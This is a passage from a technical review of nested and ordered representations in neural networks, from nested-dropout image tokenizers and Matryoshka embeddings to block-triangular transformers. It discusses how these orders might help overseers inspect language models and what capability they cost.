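In *"Principal Components" Enable A New Language of Images*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that an ordered sequence can still mix the content of a picture with low-level detail, which they call semantic-spectrum coupling. They took TiTok, an existing tokenizer, replaced all but its first k tokens with an average token, and decoded the result. They then measured how much of the decoded image's power lay at each spatial frequency. Low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and dark in an image, and high frequencies make up edges and texture.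 With few tokens, the distribution of power was wrong, and it improved together with the recognizable content as they restored more tokens. Objects became recognizable only when between half and three-quarters of the tokens were in place. Sorting the latent space of TiTok or of an older tokenizer, VQ-VAE, by PCA gave a similar result.

None of those tokenizers had learned an order through truncation, so the experiment doesn't directly show that nested dropout produces the same mixture. It is still reasonable to infer that it does, because a decoder trained to reproduce exact pixels needs the tokens to supply brightness and texture as well as content.

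The Semanticist tokenizer changes the decoder so that the tokens no longer have to supply the image's frequency spectrum. It represents each image as 256 tokens of 16 numbers. Training applies nested dropout to the tokens, replacing the dropped ones with a learned placeholder instead of zeros. The decoder is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the tokens. Such models tend to produce low frequencies first and high ones later, and they learn what the spectrum of a natural image looks like. The decoder can therefore provide a realistic spectrum by itself, and the tokens can describe content instead. In the paper's tests, images decoded from a quarter of the tokens matched the original's frequency distribution.

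This remedy makes it harder to tell what a prefix contains by decoding it. Even the first token or two can yield a sharp, coherent picture, but most of its details must come from the decoder rather than the tokens.

Wen and colleagues describe the resulting structure as provably like PCA. They assume that the tokens' contributions to the decoder's output add up and that training has reached an optimum. From this they prove that the contributions are uncorrelated, but they assert without proof that the contributions shrink from earlier tokens to later ones. The measured contributions did shrink roughly as they would in PCA.

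Wen and colleagues used a linear probe to identify an image's category from its tokens. Its accuracy on ImageNet peaked at 63.5 percent with a small number of tokens and fell as they added more. They interpret this as showing that the first few tokens contain the category and that later details obscure it. But later tokens can't remove information from earlier ones, and a probe could in principle learn to ignore them, so the decline must partly reflect how they fitted the probe. When they instead used CLIP to classify the decoded images, accuracy rose with the number of tokens. The first tokens evidently make the category easy to read, and later ones still add evidence about it.

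People also compared images decoded from the first two tokens with images generated from a written caption of the original. They saw the pictures very briefly and chose the one closer to the original. They chose each kind about equally often, which suggests that two tokens capture roughly as much of the gist as a caption does.

The meaning in the first few tokens came partly from nested dropout and partly from another model. Wen and colleagues also trained the decoder's internal states to match those of DINOv2, a network already trained to recognize what images contain. Leaving this out made little difference to reconstruction from the complete sequence, but it made the first few tokens much less informative.

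### Built-in hierarchy in ResTok

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar order in a tokenizer with 128 tokens in *ResTok*. The first 16 tokens encode the object, its position and its colour, and the rest add progressively finer detail. Their evidence is images decoded from prefixes and attention maps, which show where in the encoder each token gets its information. The encoder represents the image at four scales, and the first 16 tokens draw mainly on the two coarsest, while later tokens draw more on the two finer ones.

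The architecture makes this matching of tokens to scales likely, although Zhang and colleagues say it emerged without explicit constraints. They prevented coarser scales from using information from finer ones, and they initialized each successive group of tokens from a finer residual, which is what a coarser version of the image had missed.

The ablations suggest how much these choices matter. They use Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). A baseline that already included nested dropout scored 6.01, and adding the hierarchy and the residuals lowered this to 4.56. The same system without guidance from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, scored 11.59. These scores measure how well a generator can use the tokens but don't isolate nested dropout's effect on their order.

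### What a stronger order does to the tokens

In *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tokenizer jointly with a generator that predicts its 256 tokens in sequence. They varied only the probability of applying nested dropout during training.

| Probability of nested dropout | FID of reconstructed images | FID of generated images | Tokens predicted correctly |
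|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 3.70 | 10.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.52 | 10.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 3.32 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 1.24 | 3.50 | 17.6% |

Full-length reconstruction got worse with each increase in the nested dropout rate. But the tokens also became easier to predict, and up to a point the generated images improved despite the worse reconstruction. At the highest rate, the generator predicted tokens far more accurately, but the images were worse than at 0.5. They were still better than with no nested dropout. Chu and colleagues attribute the decline to excessive compression, which meant the image could not be reconstructed properly from the tokens.

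Easily predicted tokens can also carry almost no information. In another experiment, Chu and colleagues trained the tokenizer directly to make its tokens predictable. Prediction accuracy rose from 11.8 to 30.2 percent because the tokenizer used only about half of its vocabulary, and the FID of generated images worsened from 3.82 to 8.01. The researchers fixed this by also decoding the predicted tokens and comparing the result with the real image.

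One experiment tested whether the learned order mattered by freezing a finished tokenizer and training new generators on its tokens. FID (lower is better) was 4.10 with the original order, 7.81 with a fixed random order, and 10.27 with the order reversed. The standard training recipe combines nested dropout with several other losses, so the comparison shows that the order was useful but not which loss produced it.

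### Do prefixes of text embeddings follow a taxonomy?

Text embeddings are closer to language models, and many are already trained with the Matryoshka loss. In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, Kim and Joe (2026) asked whether the prefixes of these embeddings follow the levels of a concept taxonomy, a hierarchy in which a broad subject such as mathematics contains narrower ones. They used a Wikipedia taxonomy with 8,033 concepts on three levels and a taxonomy from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers, with 61 categories on two levels. They tested three embedding models of different designs, with 137 to 600 million parameters. All three had been trained for text search, but not on either taxonomy.

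For each concept, they found the ten nearest neighbours using only the first k dimensions, and counted how many belonged to the same category at a given level of the taxonomy. One control shuffled the dimensions before keeping the first k, which preserves the total content but destroys the order. The other kept the last k dimensions. The first k dimensions did better than both controls in all three models, with the largest advantage when k was small. They scored higher than the shuffled control in 141 of 160 combinations of model, taxonomy, level and k. Some of the remaining cases were at full width, where the scores are equal because both vectors contain the same numbers.

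This is good evidence that the early dimensions hold more than their share of information about concepts, but weaker evidence that they hold the broad distinctions in particular. The prefixes also beat the controls on the narrowest categories, so the early dimensions may simply hold more information about categories of every breadth. It would be stronger evidence if broad categories reached their full accuracy at shorter prefix lengths than narrow ones. Kim and Joe also report that category labels account for more of the variance at deeper levels, about 4 to 7 percent at the top of the Wikipedia taxonomy and 34 to 40 percent at the bottom. But they computed this over all dimensions, and the number of categories rises from 33 to 7,124, which increases the figure even by chance. They therefore treat it only as a check on consistency between models.

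A further test supports a link with generality. A measure that needs no training, applied to raw prefixes, correctly identified the more general of two related concepts for 69.1 percent of parent-child pairs and 91.3 percent of pairs two or more levels apart. For siblings, which are equally general, the result was 50 percent, as expected.

The individual dimensions did much worse. If each one tracked a concept's place in the hierarchy, a parent's value might consistently be no larger than its child's on every dimension. The raw dimensions showed this pattern no more strongly than they did after a random rotation. Kim and Joe had to train a small probe on known parent-child pairs to produce the pattern. This result is consistent with the lack of order within Matryoshka blocks.

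Lengthening the prefix also rearranged the tree. Kim and Joe used their probe to build a complete taxonomy at each of several lengths. Between lengths, 99 percent of concepts changed parents, and the trees at 64 and 768 dimensions shared under 2 percent of their links. Concepts could also gain children, as mathematics did, going from one at 64 dimensions to 19 at 256 and 68 at 768. Kim and Joe conclude that each length captures a different hierarchy. Noise could explain much of the difference, since only about 17 percent of the links in one of their Wikipedia trees matched the real taxonomy. Either way, an overseer couldn't assume that a conclusion from a short prefix would hold for a longer one.

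### Which information short prefixes lose

Tests of search systems also help show what the first dimensions contain, because some tasks need only a broad category and others need to pick out a single item. In *WeMM-Embedding* (2026), a technical report on an embedding model from WeChat, cutting the vector from 2,048 to 256 dimensions preserved 98.7 percent of performance on both image and video tasks. Performance fell more on images of documents, perhaps because they are dense with text. Shortening the vector hurt classification least, question answering more, and retrieval most, especially at 64 and 128 dimensions. This would be expected if the first dimensions identify the broad category and later ones hold the details that separate similar items.

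Short prefixes can also lose information that they seem to have room for. *Cross-lingual Matryoshka Representation Learning across Speech and Text* (2026) reports that most of the variance in the longer vectors lay along a few directions, yet short prefixes performed worst at retrieval. The paper concludes that Matryoshka training fails to retain critical information as it compresses. Retrieval may instead depend on directions with little variance, in which case it needs more dimensions than the variance suggests.

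### From encoders to language models

Broad distinctions tend to come first because truncation ranks information by how much it lowers the average loss. Information that helps a little on nearly every example therefore ranks above information that helps a great deal on very few. Suppose one feature of a text lowers a language model's loss by 0.01 nats on every token, and another lowers it by 5 nats on one token in 100,000. The first lowers the average loss by 0.01 nats and the second by 0.00005 nats, a 200-fold difference.

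The same reasoning implies that the meaning of "coarse" depends on the loss. Under a loss on pixels, it includes the overall pattern of light and dark. For distances between CLIP vectors, it means the kind of object in the picture, and for text search it seems to mean something close to the topic. For predicting the next token, the most valuable distinctions might include the language of the text, whether a word is about to end, and which part of speech comes next. An overseer would care little about some of these, and the embedding results don't show how far down the order the topic would fall. A developer could add labels to put chosen concepts first, but those concepts would then come first because the developer chose them, not because they matter most to the loss.

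These systems also differ from a language model in where the order applies. Ho and colleagues ordered a bottleneck between two networks, the tokenizers order a sequence of codes, and the embedding models order one vector at the end of the computation. In each case, the ordered numbers are a finished summary of an input. A language model's hidden state in a middle layer is an intermediate result that has to support the prediction of the next token and, through attention, supply information for later tokens. Truncating it would rank dimensions by their value for both purposes, and later layers could mix the first dimensions with the rest again.

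## How can the order be kept through every layer of a language model?

In an ordinary transformer layer, every input dimension can affect every output dimension, so an order at one layer may not hold at the next. This mixing is a problem for engineers who want one trained network to run at several sizes, because a small model inside a larger one has to work without the rest of the network. Their designs range from MatFormer, which does not rank the dimensions of the residual stream, to block-triangular transformers, in which later dimensions cannot affect earlier ones at any layer.

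### Nesting the feed-forward neurons

The MLP in each layer, also known as the feed-forward network, multiplies the hidden state by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, its neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. Devvrit, Kudugunta and colleagues (2023), in *MatFormer*, nested smaller MLPs inside this one. In sub-model i, the MLP keeps only its first m_i neurons and computes

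MLP_i(x) = σ(x W₁[1:m_i]ᵀ) W₂[1:m_i],

where σ is the nonlinear function and [1:m_i] selects the first m_i rows of a matrix. They used four sizes: an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the neurons. Each training step draws one size at random, uses it in every layer, and minimizes the ordinary next-token loss. If all four are equally likely, the first eighth of the neurons take part in every step and the last half in only one step out of four. Useful neurons therefore belong near the front, for the same reason as in nested dropout.

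After training, a developer can also choose a different size for each layer, a procedure called Mix'n'Match. Training never uses these mixed sub-models, but Devvrit and colleagues found that they perform about as well as expected for their size.

This design sorts neurons into four ranked groups but doesn't rank the dimensions of the residual stream. Every sub-model keeps the residual stream at full width, so the rotation described earlier changes none of the four losses. An overseer could use MatFormer to choose which neurons to study first, but not which dimensions of the residual stream. Devvrit and colleagues note that the same nesting could apply to attention heads and the residual stream, though most of their experiments concern the MLP, which accounts for about 60 percent of a large language model's size and computation.

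*Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) describes an open Google model built this way for phones and laptops. It comes in two sizes, E4B and E2B, and Google trained the smaller one inside the larger one, at the same time. The post describes the nesting as covering all of the transformer's components, but the method it gives for extracting intermediate sizes mainly changes the number of neurons per layer, between 8,192 and 16,384, and skips some layers. At launch, the model could not switch between the two sizes while running, though Google planned to add this later.

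It is unclear whether Google has kept the design. The model card that Google DeepMind published for the next generation, Gemma 4, again lists an E2B and an E4B, now with 35 and 42 layers. It explains their small "effective" sizes by per-layer embeddings, which are large tables that each layer uses only for quick lookups. The Gemma 4 overview from Google gives the same explanation. It adds that every Gemma 4 model comes with a dedicated draft model to speed up generation, a job that a nested sub-model could do. Neither describes E2B as part of E4B, which hints that Google dropped the nesting but doesn't establish it. (Some developers add nested sub-models only after pretraining, as Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Star Elastic*, did with a finished reasoning model.)

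### Truncating hidden states at several layers

A developer can instead apply a Matryoshka loss to the hidden states of middle layers. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *m3BERT*, did this at Microsoft with a text encoder of 12 layers and 768 dimensions. An encoder of this kind learns by filling in words that the training procedure has hidden. Their objective is

L = Σ_{l ∈ {4, 8, 12}} Σ_{d ∈ {32, 64, 128, 768}} ℓ(softmax(hˡ₁:d W₁:d + b), y).

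Here hˡ₁:d is the first d dimensions of the hidden state after layer l, W₁:d is the matching part of one shared output matrix, b is a constant for each word in the vocabulary, y is the word hidden from the model, and ℓ is the usual prediction loss. Training minimizes twelve losses together, one for each combination of three layers and four lengths. The short prefixes made this harder than ordinary pretraining. Earlier work had suggested hiding 30 percent of the words when training larger models, but that rate made training unstable here, so the team hid 15 percent.

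Each truncated state goes straight to the output matrix, so the later layers don't have to be rerun for every prefix. As a result, the order reflects how well the dimensions predict the hidden word without those layers. For example, layers 5 to 12 may depend more on other dimensions of layer 4 than on its first 32.

The loss also doesn't constrain the layers between 4, 8 and 12. Layers 5 to 8 can use all 768 dimensions of layer 4's output to compute the first 32 dimensions at layer 8. Some of the order may carry over through the residual stream, but the loss doesn't require it. An overseer who read only the first 32 dimensions at layers 4, 8 and 12 could therefore see a conclusion appear at layer 8 without seeing what produced it.

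In a final stage, Wang and colleagues trained m3BERT on 10 billion pairs of search queries and documents from advertising click logs, with a loss that brings matching pairs closer together. That stage used only layers 4 and 12 and only prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 dimensions, so its loss did not act on the last 640 dimensions of the final output. They report that m3BERT has helped match queries to keywords in Microsoft's Bing search engine since June 2025, handles more than 25,000 queries per second and brings in about 50 million dollars a year. An order in the middle layers can therefore be used in production, at least in a small encoder that produces search vectors rather than text.

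### Why shared weights do not give shared hidden states

Slimmable networks, which date from 2019, narrow the whole network and not just the MLP. A narrow sub-model uses the first dimensions of each hidden state and the top-left part of each weight matrix, so all of its weights belong to the full model too. Its hidden states nevertheless differ from the full model's, as a layer with two dimensions shows. Suppose that y = Wx with

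y₁ = 2x₁ + 1x₂
y₂ = 1x₁ + 3x₂,

and that the input is x = (4, 5). A sub-model that keeps only the first dimension computes y₁ = 2 × 4 = 8. The full model computes y₁ = 8 + 5 = 13, because the upper-right entry of W, the 1 in front of x₂, lets the second input change the first output. A second layer with the same weights widens the gap, to 16 in the sub-model and 45 in the full model.

Setting the upper-right entry to zero stops the second dimension from affecting the first. The first output is then 8 at both widths after one layer and 16 at both widths after two. The second dimension still depends on both inputs, and its value is 19 after one layer and 65 after two.

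Zaccone, Trost and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix-LM*, call the property that ordinary networks lack prefix invariance: the hidden states of a smaller sub-model are exact prefixes of the full model's at every layer. To define it for a single layer F, they divide its input and output into K consecutive blocks. Let P_s keep the first s blocks of a vector, and let M_s set every later block to zero. The layer is prefix invariant if, for every input x and every s,

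P_s F(x) = P_s F(M_s x).

The definition means that erasing all input blocks after block s leaves output blocks 1 to s unchanged. This holds exactly when each output block r depends only on input blocks 1 to r. If output block r does not depend on later input blocks, erasing them cannot change it. Conversely, setting s = r in the definition shows that output block r keeps its value when all later input blocks are erased, so it can depend only on input blocks 1 to r. For a weight matrix, the condition means that all entries above the diagonal blocks are zero, so the matrix is block-triangular.

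Adding a penalty to the loss while leaving the weights unrestricted did not achieve the same result in a test by Zaccone and colleagues. They used a slimmable version of ResNet-20, a small image network, on photographs in 100 classes. At every layer, they penalized the squared difference between sub-models of different widths in the dimensions they share. The mismatch remained and accumulated over the layers. When they widened the network step by step and reused the narrow model's results, its predictions disagreed noticeably with those from a fresh full-width run.

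The experiment used one small image network and no language model. A penalty competes with the main loss, so it was unlikely to remove the mismatch entirely. An overseer may not need exact equality, but the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty could make the mismatch small enough.

### Building a block-triangular transformer

Three papers from 2026 apply the triangular condition to a whole language model. *Fully Nested Transformers* (Trost, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduced StairFormer, a model with 1.13 billion parameters. *ShellElastic* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presented a similar design in October, and Prefix-LM, which shares several researchers with StairFormer, followed in November. All three divide the residual stream into consecutive blocks. ShellElastic calls the first block the core and the later blocks shells. In its smallest version, the core has 512 dimensions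 and each of the four shells has 128, so the model can run at widths of 512, 640, 768, 896 and 1,024.

Every operation in every layer must satisfy the condition, since a single exception would let the tail affect the prefix. The matrices that read from or write to the residual stream (the projections) are the simple case. If W_rq carries information from input block q to output block r, the designers set W_rq to zero whenever q is larger than r, which leaves

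y_r = W_r1 x₁ + W_r2 x₂ + … + W_rr x_r.

The first shell, for example, can use the core and its own previous contents, but not the second shell.

Normalization can also let later dimensions affect earlier ones, because the root mean square in RMSNorm depends on every dimension. For example, in a state of (3, 4) with one dimension in each block, the first dimension becomes 1 when normalized alone but 0.85 when the second is included, because the root mean square rises from 3 to about 3.54. StairFormer and Prefix-LM prevent this by normalizing each block with statistics from that block and all earlier ones, which gives (1, 1.13). ShellElastic normalizes each block separately.

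With blocks this small, ShellElastic's rule would give (1, 1) and erase everything about the two numbers except their signs, so it suits only fairly wide blocks. In ordinary transformers, outlier channels seem to shrink the other dimensions. Both rules stop a large outlier in a late block from doing this to earlier dimensions, so an early block would need its own outlier or some other way to rescale itself. None of this work appears to have tested that.

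Attention copies information between tokens through several heads. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, uses the queries and keys to weight each earlier token, and averages the values with those weights. The designs assign every head to a block. A head in block q computes its queries, keys and values from blocks 1 to q only, and the output projection lets it write only to block q and later blocks. Activating more heads therefore doesn't change the earlier heads' results. A block boundary must not split a head, so ShellElastic makes every block a multiple of the width of one head, which is 128 dimensions in its main models. Many recent models save memory by sharing one set of keys and values among several heads, and those heads must then belong to the same block.

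In the feed-forward network, each group of neurons corresponds to one block. Neurons in group r read from blocks 1 to r of the residual stream and write to block r and later ones. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so it can't carry information between groups. Adding each layer's output to the residual stream doesn't move information between blocks either, because it only combines matching dimensions.

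At the end, a readout turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. ShellElastic gives each supported width its own normalization and readout matrix. Prefix-LM shares one matrix, split by blocks into A₁ to A_K, and adds up the contributions:

z_s = b + A₁h₁ + A₂h₂ + … + A_s h_s,

where h_r is block r of the final hidden state and z_s holds the scores at width s. Each block thus adds a correction to the prediction of the blocks before it. An overseer could inspect that correction directly, for instance by listing the tokens whose scores the last block raised most.

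| | StairFormer | ShellElastic | Prefix-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widths of the blocks | equal | wide first block, thinner later ones | equal or unequal |
| Statistics that normalize a block | that block and all earlier ones | that block alone | that block and all earlier ones |
| Readout | one shared matrix | one matrix per width | one shared matrix, summed block by block |

### One pass gives every sub-model's prediction

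If two operations are each prefix invariant, so is the result of applying one after the other, provided that their blocks line up. The property therefore extends from single operations to a layer and from one layer to the whole network. Jin and colleagues state the result as

T_s(E_s[u]) = P_s(T_t(E_t[u])) for s ≤ t,

where u is a text, E_s looks up the first dimensions of its token embeddings, and T_s runs all the layers at width s. Running the small model gives the same hidden states as running the larger one and cutting off the tail. A single full-width pass thus contains the hidden states of every sub-model, and the readouts turn them into every sub-model's predictions.

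Jin and colleagues compared one shared pass with five separate runs on a two-layer version of their model. The scores matched exactly, and the gradients differed by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸. In practice, rounding can cause small discrepancies, because a computer may add the same numbers in a different order at different widths. Zaccone and colleagues found that the discrepancies were worse in BF16, a common low-precision number format, and used the more precise FP16 instead.

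The result removes most of the expense of training on many prefixes, because a block-triangular network needs only one run through its layers, plus a readout and a loss for each width. ShellElastic therefore trains all its widths at every step, minimizing

L = (Σ_s ω_s ℓ_s) / (Σ_s ω_s),

where ℓ_s is the next-token loss at width s, with a small extra term that stabilizes the scores. The weight ω_s is 4 for the full width and 1 for each of the others.

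In Prefix-LM, only the full-width prediction learns from the correct token. Every smaller width learns to imitate the next larger one. With p_s for the predicted probabilities at width s, the objective is

L = (1/K) [CE(p_K, y) + Σ_{s<K} KL(p_{s+1} ‖ p_s)].

CE is the ordinary loss against the correct token y, and KL measures how far the smaller width's probabilities are from those of the larger one, which training treats as fixed. Because the readout is a sum, the gradients simplify. In a model with three blocks, the first block contributes to all three predictions, and the gradient on its contribution to the scores is

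(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + (p₃ − y) = p₁ − y,

divided by 3. This is what the first block would receive if it were learning the correct token by itself. The second block's gradient is p₂ − y, so it learns to correct whatever error remains once the first block has made its contribution.

The early blocks also serve as input to the later ones, which affects what the early blocks learn. When Jin and colleagues stopped the wider models' losses from training the final features of the narrower ones in one ShellElastic experiment, the average loss rose by 0.047 nats. So in the standard version, the core is a compromise between predicting as well as it can alone and providing the features that wider models need.

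Triangular weights prevent the tail from influencing the prefix, but they don't make the prefix a good predictor. Even with these weights, a full-width loss alone would not directly train the first block to make a complete prediction. Per-width losses do this by also training the model's predictions at smaller widths.

In Prefix-LM, deleting the tail at every layer gives exactly the smaller sub-model, so the tail's importance is the difference in loss between the two widths. That difference is an average over text, and extra dimensions evidently make many individual predictions worse. In the smallest ShellElastic family, at least one narrower sub-model gave the correct token a higher probability than the full model did on 71 percent of tokens. This doesn't mean the tail is useless, because the figure would be 80 percent if all five widths were equally good.

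Zaccone and colleagues used prefix invariance to speed up text generation. Their model starts each token at the smallest width, and a small network estimates how far the resulting prediction is from the full model's. If the estimate is too high, the model adds the next block of dimensions and keeps everything it has already computed, including the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. If a token stops early, the model never computes its remaining dimensions, so later tokens that run at a greater width lack some of the stored keys and values they would normally use. The model can compute these afterwards, which is exact but slow, or leave them out, which is faster but means the wide model's output no longer matches an ordinary full-width run.

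### How fine the order can be

Like the Matryoshka loss, block-triangular weights order the blocks but not the dimensions inside them, because rotating the dimensions within a block still doesn't change the model's predictions. The first 512 dimensions of the small ShellElastic model are therefore unranked among themselves, as are the first 768 in Prefix-LM's version of the Llama 3.2 architecture, which has widths of 768, 1,536 and 2,048. Neither model's ordering would help an overseer who planned to read fifty dimensions choose which fifty.

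This coarse start is efficient. Jin and colleagues compared designs with the same number of parameters and the same number of widths, each with one wide block in a different position. Putting the wide block first gave the lowest loss, or close to the lowest, at every width the designs shared. Zaccone and colleagues instead trained a GPT-2 model with twelve evenly spaced widths. But using more blocks sets more of each hidden weight matrix to zero. The small ShellElastic model keeps 42 of every 64 parts of a hidden weight matrix. Five equal blocks would keep 15 of 25, and blocks of a single dimension would keep slightly more than half.

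In principle, the order could go down to single dimensions. Zaccone and colleagues prove this for networks made only of linear layers, with unrestricted matrices at the two ends. At any depth, such a network can produce the best possible approximation at every width at once, even with the zeros in place. This is the counterpart of the earlier PCA result for autoencoders, and neither result extends to nonlinear layers.

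The proofs also don't cover mixture-of-experts routing, which is common in large models. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. If the router read the whole hidden state, the tail would affect which networks process the prefix, so the prefix would no longer be independent of the tail. Jin and colleagues say that this kind of routing needs a separate argument. One solution would be to restrict the router to the first block. Zaccone and colleagues do something similar with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention that carries a running summary of the text. They use only the first block to compute the parts that all heads share. Neither team tested a mixture-of-experts model, and their largest models have about 2 billion parameters.

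### Stacking wider models on narrower ones

In *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (August 2026), Godey and Artzi obtained several models from one pass without triangular weights. Their design runs the small model first and feeds its output into a wider one. The largest suite has 24 layers of width 1,024, then 10 of width 2,304, then 5 of width 4,352. Stopping after the first, second or third group of layers gives a model with 500 million, 1.5 billion or 3 billion parameters, respectively.

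Where two parts meet, the wider part needs more dimensions than the narrower one supplies. Godey and Artzi fill the extra dimensions with a new embedding of the token. Because a transformer's output is usually much larger than an embedding, they first rescale it to the same overall size:

õ = o · ‖e‖ / ‖o‖,

where o is the narrower part's output and e is the new embedding. The wider part starts from the two joined together. Each part has its own readout, and its loss is

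ℒ_m = (1 − α) CE_m + α D_m,

where CE_m is the ordinary next-token loss and D_m measures how badly part m imitates the largest model. They set α to 0.3 in the main experiment, and the largest model learns from the text alone.

The small model's hidden states stay intact here because the wider layers come after it, so the parts are ordered by depth. Within the wider parts, ordinary dense layers can immediately mix the inherited dimensions with the new ones, so the first 1,024 dimensions have no special status after the 24th layer. An overseer could study the small model as a self-contained first stage, but would have no ranking of dimensions for the last 15 layers, which hold most of the parameters.

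Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Telescopic Language Models*, kept this architecture and changed the objective. At each step they draw a random depth k and minimize

ℓ(F_k(x), y) + ℓ(F_N(x), y),

where F_k is the prediction after the first k layers and F_N that of the full model. This is nested dropout applied to layers instead of dimensions, with the full-model term added so that the complete network trains at every step.

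In a test on a suite with 20 layers, Godey and Artzi's objective, which trains only three exits, gave a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of around 20 at those exits but between 100 and 100,000 or more at other depths. Training exits at random depths instead made all 20 work, and perplexity fell smoothly from 81 after one layer to 15 after all of them.

Unlike the order in the stacked suites, an order over dimensions can hold at cut-offs that weren't used in training. MatFormer's untrained combinations work well, and so do Matryoshka embeddings cut between their trained lengths. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the readouts. MatFormer trains a single readout at every step, whereas each readout in the stacked suites learns to decode the hidden state at only one depth. However, retraining the readouts alone recovered only part of the loss, so the layers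 had also adapted to the three exits.

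## How much capability does the order cost?

Jin and colleagues compared ordered models at full width with ordinary ones that had the same number of parameters and the same training data, at three sizes. Their block-triangular model, ShellElastic, had a loss 0.03 to 0.06 nats higher than that of the ordinary transformers, about the increase from making an ordinary model a fifth to a third smaller. Other teams report increases from almost nothing to 5 percent of the loss. These results vary largely because the teams imposed orders of different strictness.

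### Ordered and ordinary models of the same size

At each scale, Jin and colleagues trained one ShellElastic model with five widths, then five ordinary transformers whose parameter counts matched those widths to within about 3 percent. Each ordinary model was trained on as many tokens as the whole ShellElastic run. The table compares the loss of the largest model of each kind on web text kept out of training.

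| Approximate parameters | Training tokens | Loss, ordinary | Loss, ShellElastic | Gap in nats | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, ShellElastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 million | 6.6 billion | 3.191 | 3.240 | 0.049 | 24.3 | 25.5 |
| 906 million | 26.2 billion | 2.870 | 2.925 | 0.055 | 17.6 | 18.6 |
| 1.69 billion | 52.4 billion | 2.767 | 2.796 | 0.029 | 15.9 | 16.4 |

Ordering the dimensions therefore raised perplexity by 5.0, 5.7 and 2.9 percent. The first two rows are averages of three runs, and the last is from a single run. Repeated runs of the narrowest models at the smallest scale varied by only a few thousandths of a nat, so the gaps are probably real. However, the repeats shared a random seed, so they may understate the variation.

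The team also tested the models on 13 sets of questions, with five worked examples each time. The ordered models averaged 36.9, 43.0 and 44.5 percent, against 37.1, 43.1 and 46.1 for the ordinary ones. Guessing would score about 29 percent, so the smaller models may be too close to chance for a difference to be visible. The largest pair has the smallest gap in loss but the largest gap in accuracy. This may be noise, since there was only one run of each model, but it is a reason not to read too much into the 0.029.

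### The gap in parameters and compute

Jin and colleagues' ordinary models also show how the loss falls with size when the data stay the same. Interpolating between them gives the size of the ordinary model that would match each ordered one:

| ShellElastic parameters | Ordinary model with the same loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 280 million | about 217 million | 22% |
| 912 million | about 616 million | 32% |
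| 1.70 billion | about 1.36 billion | 20% |

Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so the ordered models needed about 25 to 50 percent more compute to reach the same loss. This estimate is a rough conversion from a handful of points, not a fitted scaling law. It also assumes that the software skips the blocks of zeros in the weights, which doesn't happen automatically. When Zaccone and colleagues scattered zeros at random through a dense model, it ran 40 percent slower, though they found that the block pattern suits graphics processors much better.

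Some of the gap at the smallest scale may come from how the parameters are split between the vocabulary tables and the layers. Zeros don't count as parameters, so a triangular model must be wider than an ordinary one to reach the same total. The smallest ShellElastic has 1,024 dimensions, while its ordinary counterpart has 640. Both models store a vector for each vocabulary entry at the input and another at the output, so these tables grow with width. They take up about 103 million parameters in the ordered model and 65 million in the ordinary one, which leaves the ordered model's layers with 21 percent fewer nonzero weights. At the larger scales, the shortfall is about 8 and 3 percent. Vocabulary tables are only a small share of a very large model, so this part of the gap should shrink as models grow. It can't explain the whole gap, which grew slightly between the first scale and the second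 even though the shortfall shrank.

An extra 25 to 50 percent is a lot to add to an expensive training run, but some other ways of making models readable require far more compute. In 2025, OpenAI described weight-sparse transformers, whose training forces nearly all the weights to zero so that people can trace individual circuits. Those models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary models with the same ability.

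### Zeros in the weights and losses on the prefixes

A block-triangular model loses capability for two reasons. The zeros in its weight matrices remove connections that an ordinary model could use, and the losses on shorter prefixes train the early dimensions to work at several widths rather than only at full width.

At their smallest scale, Jin and colleagues separated the effect of the prefix losses (the losses at the four narrower widths) from that of the architecture. They let the prefix losses train only their own readouts and not the layers underneath, and the full-width loss fell from 3.240 to 3.226. The prefix losses therefore account for about 0.014 of the 0.049-nat increase, and the remaining 0.035 comes from the architecture, including its larger vocabulary tables. But when the prefix losses didn't train the layers, the first 512 dimensions predicted badly, with a loss of 3.93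 instead of 3.41. For an overseer who wants the first block to hold a usable prediction, an extra 0.014 nats seems reasonable.

A developer can also adjust this trade-off by changing the weights on the losses. When Jin and colleagues raised the weight on the full-width loss from 1 to 6 and left the others at 1, the full-width loss fell by 0.015 nats, while the average loss over all five widths rose by 0.007 nats.

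The way the prefixes learn matters too. Training a small model to imitate a large one often helps the small model. But three teams found that having every prefix imitate the full model can hurt the full model:

- In ShellElastic, it lowered the loss of the smallest width by up to 0.034 nats and raised that of the full width by up to 0.008.
- In a 200-million-parameter suite that Godey and Artzi trained, perplexity at the largest size was 15.46 without imitation and 15.62 with it.
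- In Zaccone and colleagues' GPT-2 with twelve widths, the full-width loss was 3.465 when every width learned from the text and 3.494 when the smaller ones imitated the full model.

All three teams held the full model's predictions fixed as a target, so the damage presumably came through the shared weights. Zaccone and colleagues avoided this damage by training each width to imitate the next larger one. This gave a loss of 3.461 at full width and lowered the average over the twelve widths from 3.969 to 3.863. This suggests that prefixes can be improved without making the full model worse, at least once the triangular weights are in place.

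### Why the estimates disagree

Zaccone and colleagues estimate the penalty from triangular weights at about 5 percent, measured on GPT-2 with twelve equal blocks. They trained a separate model for each width and compared it with a dense model that had the same number of parameters and was trained on the same amount of text. The separate models kept the pattern of zeros but used no losses on shorter prefixes, so the figure covers only the effect of the architecture.

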